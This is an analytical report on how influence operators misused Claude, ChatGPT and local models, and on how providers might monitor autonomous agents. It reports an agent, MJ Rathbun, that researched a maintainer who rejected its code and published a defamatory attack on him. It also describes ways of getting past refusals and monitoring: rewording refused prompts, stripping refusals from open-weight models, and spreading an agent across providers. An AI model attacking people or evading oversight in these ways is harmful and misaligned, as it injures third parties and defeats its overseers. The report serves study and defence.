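When a model refuses a request, the operator can ask again in milder words. A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to help grade its staff partly on their politics. Anthropic reports that when Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring.

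BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind the Malaysian election platform, softened its wording in a similar way. It presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, although its own documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The company used Claude to build or run four main parts:

- a targeting system that used census data and millions of voter records to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies
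- software for managing about a thousand fake X accounts and inflating view counts
- a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse"
- dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups

The news site copied reports from real Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under invented bylines. It also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media, including Sputnik and Xinhua, after removing any sign of their source. Malaysian readers would have taken the articles for independent local reporting.

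Claude refused some requests, fully or in part. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. Claude's own research also found nothing to support the allegations. The company responded by negotiating cleaner wording and kept building towards the same capability. Anthropic doesn't say how much Claude helped the company after each change.

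Rewording a refused request can hide its purpose from a model that receives only the new version. A reviewer who reads the account's history can see both versions, and the purpose may be plain in the refused one. Honest customers, such as a novelist writing a convincing villain, also rephrase refused requests, so the reviewer still has to look at what the customer is building.

The platform still had little reach when Anthropic found the account. A linked YouTube channel had only one video. The company's dashboards recorded views and likes in the millions for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those numbers. The company had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

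The ban ended that account's access to Claude, but the company presumably kept the code it already had. An operator who needs only software has to avoid detection just until the software works, whereas one who needs new articles every day has to avoid it for as long as the site runs.

### Text edited to look human

Operators also try to remove the marks of AI writing. This may fool readers and social media companies, but it hides little from the provider if the operator asks the model to do the editing. The user in Kenya asked Claude to make batches of 50 drafted tweets sound more human, so Anthropic had both the tweets and the request to disguise them. Editing by hand leaves no such request, but it is slow, so the operator loses much of the time saved by automation. The provider may still have the original text.

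A request to sound less like a machine is weak evidence of deceit, because students and marketing departments make it too. The Kenyan user's instruction to imitate spontaneous public comment is much stronger evidence.

### Operators who studied detection

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who had studied how a social media company finds fake accounts. The operators, whose campaign OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

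The team wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. It then posted the comments on X, posing as Americans. It used a real regional newspaper's report on the price of power capacity for one comic strip, and its posts linked to genuine news stories. It also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. When the team asked for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

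The team also had ChatGPT edit its work reports, so OpenAI had records of them. One report analysed Facebook's groups, advertising, recommendations and reporting system. It covered how to build believable personas, keep backup accounts and prevent Facebook from noticing that the accounts were working together.

This planning does not appear to have brought the team much of an audience, as OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI has an interest in how people see this case, because the campaign attacked the data centres that OpenAI's business needs. The company acknowledges that the debate about data centres is legitimate and that the campaign exploited existing concerns.

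The same report describes a related group of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not have linked them to a second Chinese campaign from prompts alone. It made the link because they repeatedly interacted with that campaign's accounts and amplified their posts.

### Models on the operator's own machines

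An operator can avoid model providers by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No provider then receives the prompts or has an account to ban, so providers cannot detect these operations.

The models' built-in refusals do little to stop operators either. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models whose safety training people had altered. The researchers tested 20 of the altered models on harmful requests, including some for election disinformation. Unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the altered ones complied with substantially more.

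The campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT had refused to help plan, was part of a much larger Chinese effort that its organisers called "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned about it from progress reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish. According to the reports, one province had 300 people working on such operations, and other provinces had similar teams. The teams ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and their methods included filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts and forging documents. Teams in the user's province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models, and the effort as a whole appeared to rely mainly on locally run models.

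OpenAI couldn't confirm the claims about models, but it found public traces of some of the operations. For example, the user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and the broadcaster Voice of America had reported on a hoax of this kind in 2023. According to the reports, some operations failed. Social media companies removed within days almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

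If the user had polished the reports with a local model, OpenAI might have seen only the refused plan. Some operators keep using the big providers even when they have alternatives. OpenAI found it ironic that the campaigns against American AI had used American AI, and said it couldn't determine why they had done so.

### CopyCop

CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, appears to have switched from a provider's models to its own. John Mark Dougan, an American former police officer who lives in Russia, very likely runs its websites. Press reports quoted by Nieman Lab said he had filled more than 160 fake news sites with tens of thousands of articles, using ChatGPT and other tools. While he was using ChatGPT, OpenAI had a chance of finding him through his prompts.

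By 2025, the network was probably using altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, according to the security company Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. The company bases this partly on Dougan's own statements. In a television interview, he also showed a script that called software for running models locally. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, reportedly helped pay for the servers.

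The move lowered the quality of the articles. One published article still contained a note from the model about formatting its reply and its January 2023 knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future thinks altering a model to remove its refusals can make it worse at following instructions. But the models it identified were small, and much better ones are now free to download, so a new operator would probably leave fewer such traces.

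Running its own models did not hide the network's websites. The operators registered 35 sites aimed at Americans in one day, and almost certainly hosted them all at one network address. They used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register clusters of French sites. Several other sites still had their web template's sample masthead, "The World Times".

Outsiders can follow these traces without seeing the operator's prompts. VIGINUM, Microsoft, the EU's diplomatic service, Clemson University and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, have reported on the network. Social media companies can see the accounts that spread its articles. AI companies can still act against the finished articles, and Recorded Future urges them to keep their search tools from repeating what such sites publish.

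In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that the data includes a simulation of the program he developed to spread disinformation articles in bulk with AI. The German newsroom Correctiv checked samples, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the data. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data also contains proofs of payment from 2022 and 2023 for the fake websites, which Dougan regularly received from a man whom earlier media reports had placed in a GRU unit.

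Finding the network has not been enough to stop it. The EU sanctioned Dougan in 2025, but the network tried to stir up tensions before two German state elections the following year, Hock reports. Hosting companies can remove a website and social media companies can close an account, but no outsider can switch off a model that runs on the operator's own server.

### What the published cases leave out

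Providers can describe only the evasion that failed, so their reports make operators look more careless than they are. Suppose 100 operations use one provider's models, half of them careful and half careless, and the provider catches 20 of the careless ones and 2 of the careful ones. If it publishes every case, careless operations will make up 91% of the published cases (20 of 22) but only 38% of the operations still running (30 of 78).

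Many of the operators who were caught had tried to hide their location, but we can't conclude that this tactic fails without knowing how many undetected operators also use it.

CopyCop gives some idea of what providers' reports can miss. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale, whereas Anthropic put only one of its own influence cases above Category Three. CopyCop relies on influencers to spread its stories, so its local models probably don't explain its reach. Outsiders still found CopyCop, but an operator with a local model, a modest audience and separately hosted sites might not appear in anyone's report.

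Providers could roughly estimate how many of the operations using their models they miss. Outside researchers would give a provider a list of operations they had found without its help, and the provider would search its records for them. If it found accounts for 20 but had already detected only 5 of them, its detection rate for that group would be 25%. The rate for all operations would probably be lower, because operations that outsiders can find are likely to be easier for the provider to find too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives such a figure in its 2026 threat reports.

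## What carries over to monitoring autonomous agents

In every case so far, a customer deliberately used a model to produce deceptive material. This is misuse by the customer, even when an agent such as "Viktor" does most of the work. But an agent can also publish something harmful that its owner never asked for, which is misconduct by the agent.

A provider needs to respond differently to a customer running fake newspapers and to the owner of an agent that has gone wrong. The customer can exploit a warning, but the agent's owner may not know about the problem and is usually the person who can stop it fastest.

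### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The agent had offered a small performance improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Daring Fireball's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation that the project had seen a surge of poor AI-written contributions. The project therefore required a human who could show that they understood any new code, so Shambaugh closed the agent's request.

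The agent replied with a link to an article on its own blog. In his first post about the case (copied on Longterm Wiki), Shambaugh says the agent researched his past contributions and accused him of hypocrisy, prejudice and fear of competition. It also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

The agent's article persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth making anyway.

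The agent's owner came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. Shambaugh published the owner's account on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The owner had told it to set its own reminders to find projects, submit code and answer comments, and to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment to the owner, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

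The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional". The agent posted an apology but left the article online, and the owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The code request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for someone to have researched them by hand. This is good evidence that software wrote the article, but the owner could still have ordered it with one short message. The evidence on whether the owner did so is mostly the owner's word and the agent's comments, and an anonymous owner has a reason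 to understate their role.

Even in the owner's version of events, the owner was partly responsible for the agent's misconduct, having told it to answer people without asking first. Anthropic's rules make users responsible for what their agents do, so a customer in this position could lose an account over something they never told the agent to do.

### What the model providers could have seen

Neither Shambaugh nor the owner names the models involved. The owner switched between several providers so that no single company would see everything the agent did.

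This may have hidden less of the attack than the owner expected. An agent's software normally sends the model the relevant history with each request, so the provider whose model drafted the article probably received Shambaugh's refusal, the research about him and the agent's standing instructions. If the same model then issued the command to publish, that provider had almost the whole event in its records.

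A single request could have revealed more than any one article from LKM's newsrooms did. A classifier could look for an attack on a named private person followed by a command to publish it. But such a classifier would also flag a customer complaining about a builder, and it couldn't tell whether the agent's owner had approved the text.

### How much freedom people give their agents

In a publishing operation, a lack of human review is at least a reason to look more closely, but owners of agents often want them to work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from Claude Code and Anthropic's API to examine how much owners let their agents work alone in late 2025 and early 2026.

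Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic doesn't think better models were the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the product or given it more ambitious work.

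Monitoring turn length can miss an agent like Rathbun, which worked from scheduled reminders. Such an agent can be active for 59 hours without taking a long turn.

Anthropic also compared how new and experienced users supervised Claude Code:

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without asking for approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
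| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic thinks people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An owner who tells an agent not to ask questions removes this check as well.

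Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on its API, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Claude judged each call from its context and found that 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

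Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement where there was none. But it acknowledges that people may review an agent's work later, in a customer's own system, where Anthropic can't see them. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 73%. Anthropic also couldn't always tell whether an action, such as an agent's order for a financial trade, was real or part of a test.

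If a provider flagged every call without a visible human, it would flag 27% of this sample, or about 270,000 calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where unattended work is ordinary. Misconduct is presumably far rarer, so most flags would be false positives and the rule would be useless by itself. Agents have since become more common. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

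### Following a whole run

Providers found some publishing operations by looking at many requests together, for example with hierarchical summarisation. This approach also suits agents, but it is harder to decide which of their requests belong together. A company may run thousands of agents through one account, and Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions. A summary of everything the company does could easily omit one agent's misconduct.

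When long runs are normal, a provider can learn more by comparing an agent with its own past behavior than with other customers' agents. Rathbun's job was to fix bugs in scientific software. Researching a maintainer's personal life clearly departed from that job, although it would have been unremarkable for an agent that helps journalists.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes activity logs as a way to follow such changes. These logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, including the tools it uses and changes to its memory. Investigators can use them to work out what went wrong, sometimes long after the agent has stopped. If an owner starts a new agent with the old one's memory, investigators may have to combine the two agents' logs.

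Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen, without requiring anyone to store them. It works best for clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could pause an agent until the company running it confirms that the user approves, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. A pause before publication would have given Rathbun's owner a chance to read the article, though judging by the owner's usual replies, they might have approved it without reading it.

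Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It expects them to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, since experienced users tend to watch an agent and step in when needed. It thinks rules should focus on whether people can do that effectively.

### Instructions that the agent can rewrite

A publishing operation's standing instructions can be incriminating, as the mission in "Deadshot's" master file was. Rathbun's instructions were fairly tame. They told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God", should have strong opinions and shouldn't stand down when it was right. They also told it not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. A provider searching these instructions for forbidden purposes would probably have found none, and plenty of hobbyists give their agents a similarly brash personality.

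The agent could also edit the file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to update its description of itself as it learns, and Rathbun's owner didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added or changed. Shambaugh thinks the file was probably a mixture of human and model writing, since some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author and others read like a model's writing.

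Investigators recognise a publishing operation by instructions that stay the same. When an agent maintains its own memory file, changes to that file matter more. A provider that stored the requests could compare successive versions of the file, find when a line appeared and tell the agent's owner. But if the owner rotates between providers, each provider sees only the versions sent to its own models.

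Legitimate agents often edit their memories, for example to record a project's formatting rules. Alerts about every edit would soon become a nuisance, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may ignore flags that are too frequent. Alerts about changes to the agent's goals or limits would be more useful, although a model would have to identify those changes.

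### Finding someone who can answer for an agent

Unlike twenty-nine accounts with one hidden owner, a thousand agents working openly for one company are not suspicious. But with so many agents, and with one agent able to start others to handle parts of a task, an investigator needs to know which agent acted and who is responsible for it, even when nobody has tried to hide the connection.

IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* describes a workshop whose participants warned of a "traceability crisis", because current login and record-keeping systems assume that an identifiable human is behind each action. Rathbun was openly an agent, with a public GitHub account and blog, but people couldn't find its owner until the owner came forward.

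Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal includes agent identifiers, which indicate to a website or another party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. The identifier could be an extra line in the header of a web request. It could also point to an "agent card" listing the agent's underlying model, tools, goals and user.

Their 2025 paper adds identity binding, which is checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate and the registry behind it. The owner's name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

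If GitHub had required such an identifier, Rathbun would have presented it when it submitted its code, and GitHub would have kept a record. Shambaugh could then have reported the article, and the intermediary could have asked the owner to stop the agent without telling Shambaugh who the owner was.

Identifiers could also give owners an alternative to constant supervision. *Binding Agent ID*, a proposal from December 2025, argues that when nobody can be held accountable for an agent, people must either confirm its every step, which reduces it to a tool, or accept the risk of abuse.

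Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal for agent identifiers is weakest when owners run the agent's software themselves, because it relies mainly on deployers, the companies that run agents or models for users, to attach the identifiers. Chan and colleagues also foresaw that someone might assemble an agent from several companies' systems, none of which looked important enough to monitor by itself. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent might get around this by using the site as a person would.

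### Checking what an agent did

As with published articles, providers often need outside evidence to learn the effects of an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of one agent passing harmful code to another. The company running the first agent wouldn't see the damage to the second.

One proposal is a system for people and other agents to report incidents. It would be especially useful for monitoring agents that run on their owners' machines, where no intermediary can watch them. But agents could flood the system with convincing false reports, so somebody would have to filter those out.

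Press coverage does not always reliably confirm what an agent did. The technology news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. An investigator checking Rathbun's conduct would have done better to read the original GitHub discussion and the agent's blog.

When an agent misbehaves, the provider can often ask its owner for evidence. A business whose agent has emailed the wrong customers has good reason to share its logs and help undo the mistake. Alerting the owner directly works well in such cases, but only if the owner cares enough to act.

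### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Companies have adopted these measures unevenly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise their traffic. Most of the 30 didn't disclose by default that they were AI. BrowserUse advertised an agent that could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

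Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature doesn't identify the user, but OpenAI could presumably match a reported request to an account if it still had the records.

Businesses have made more progress with logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) recommends, as basic controls, that companies record each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, and give every running agent its own identifier so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies that follow it to do this kind of logging. But the logs belong to those companies, and a model provider may never see them.

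Other work is still at the proposal stage. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an internet standards draft from May, describes how each participant could keep its own records and pass along enough context for investigators to link them. This could help with an agent that uses several providers, if all of them took part. The US standards agency NIST has asked for comments on identifying agents and controlling their permissions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this may lead to a demonstration project, but NIST's work is not binding.

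These efforts mostly reach companies that must satisfy customers and auditors. A hobbyist like Rathbun's owner has little reason to adopt any of them unless a service such as GitHub requires it.

### Privacy, cost and concentration of power

If people use agents to shop, write letters and look for work, a log of an agent's activity records much of its user's life. Governments or companies could abuse it, and thieves could use it to choose victims. Identity binding could also discourage whistleblowers, who may need to act anonymously.

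Chan and colleagues acknowledge these dangers in both papers. Their 2024 paper recommends collecting no more than the risk justifies and giving each party the least access it needs. For example, a regulator might receive only totals and have to show a compelling need before seeing a named user's records. This is reasonable for a stock-trading agent, which can do a lot of damage and works in a field that already keeps detailed records. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes blog posts, because blogging seems harmless until the agent publishes an attack on someone.

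Monitoring also costs money, because every check by a model uses computing power. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that a cheaper model or a smaller budget may make the checks less effective. They expect companies to offer some oversight because it makes agents more useful, but doubt that the market will provide enough. A company has less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers such as Shambaugh, who was not a customer of anyone involved. Providers could reduce the cost by reserving closer checks for actions such as publishing, paying and deleting.

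The objection about power is about who would decide which agents are acceptable. If banks and websites admitted only agents from a few certified companies, users would have to accept those companies' terms, including excessive logging. Someone who needed an agent in a less common language might find that none of the approved ones worked well. If the few companies that dominate cloud computing had to monitor the agents on their machines, they would also be able to observe much of society.

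In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and free tools that let anyone add an identifier. Their example is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Services could also require identifiers only for risky activities, and courts could count compliance in an owner's favour when deciding liability.

An open system of this kind would leave room for small developers and people who run their own agents. It would do less against deliberate deception, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use. A certificate can even mislead. Their 2025 paper cites research that found websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.
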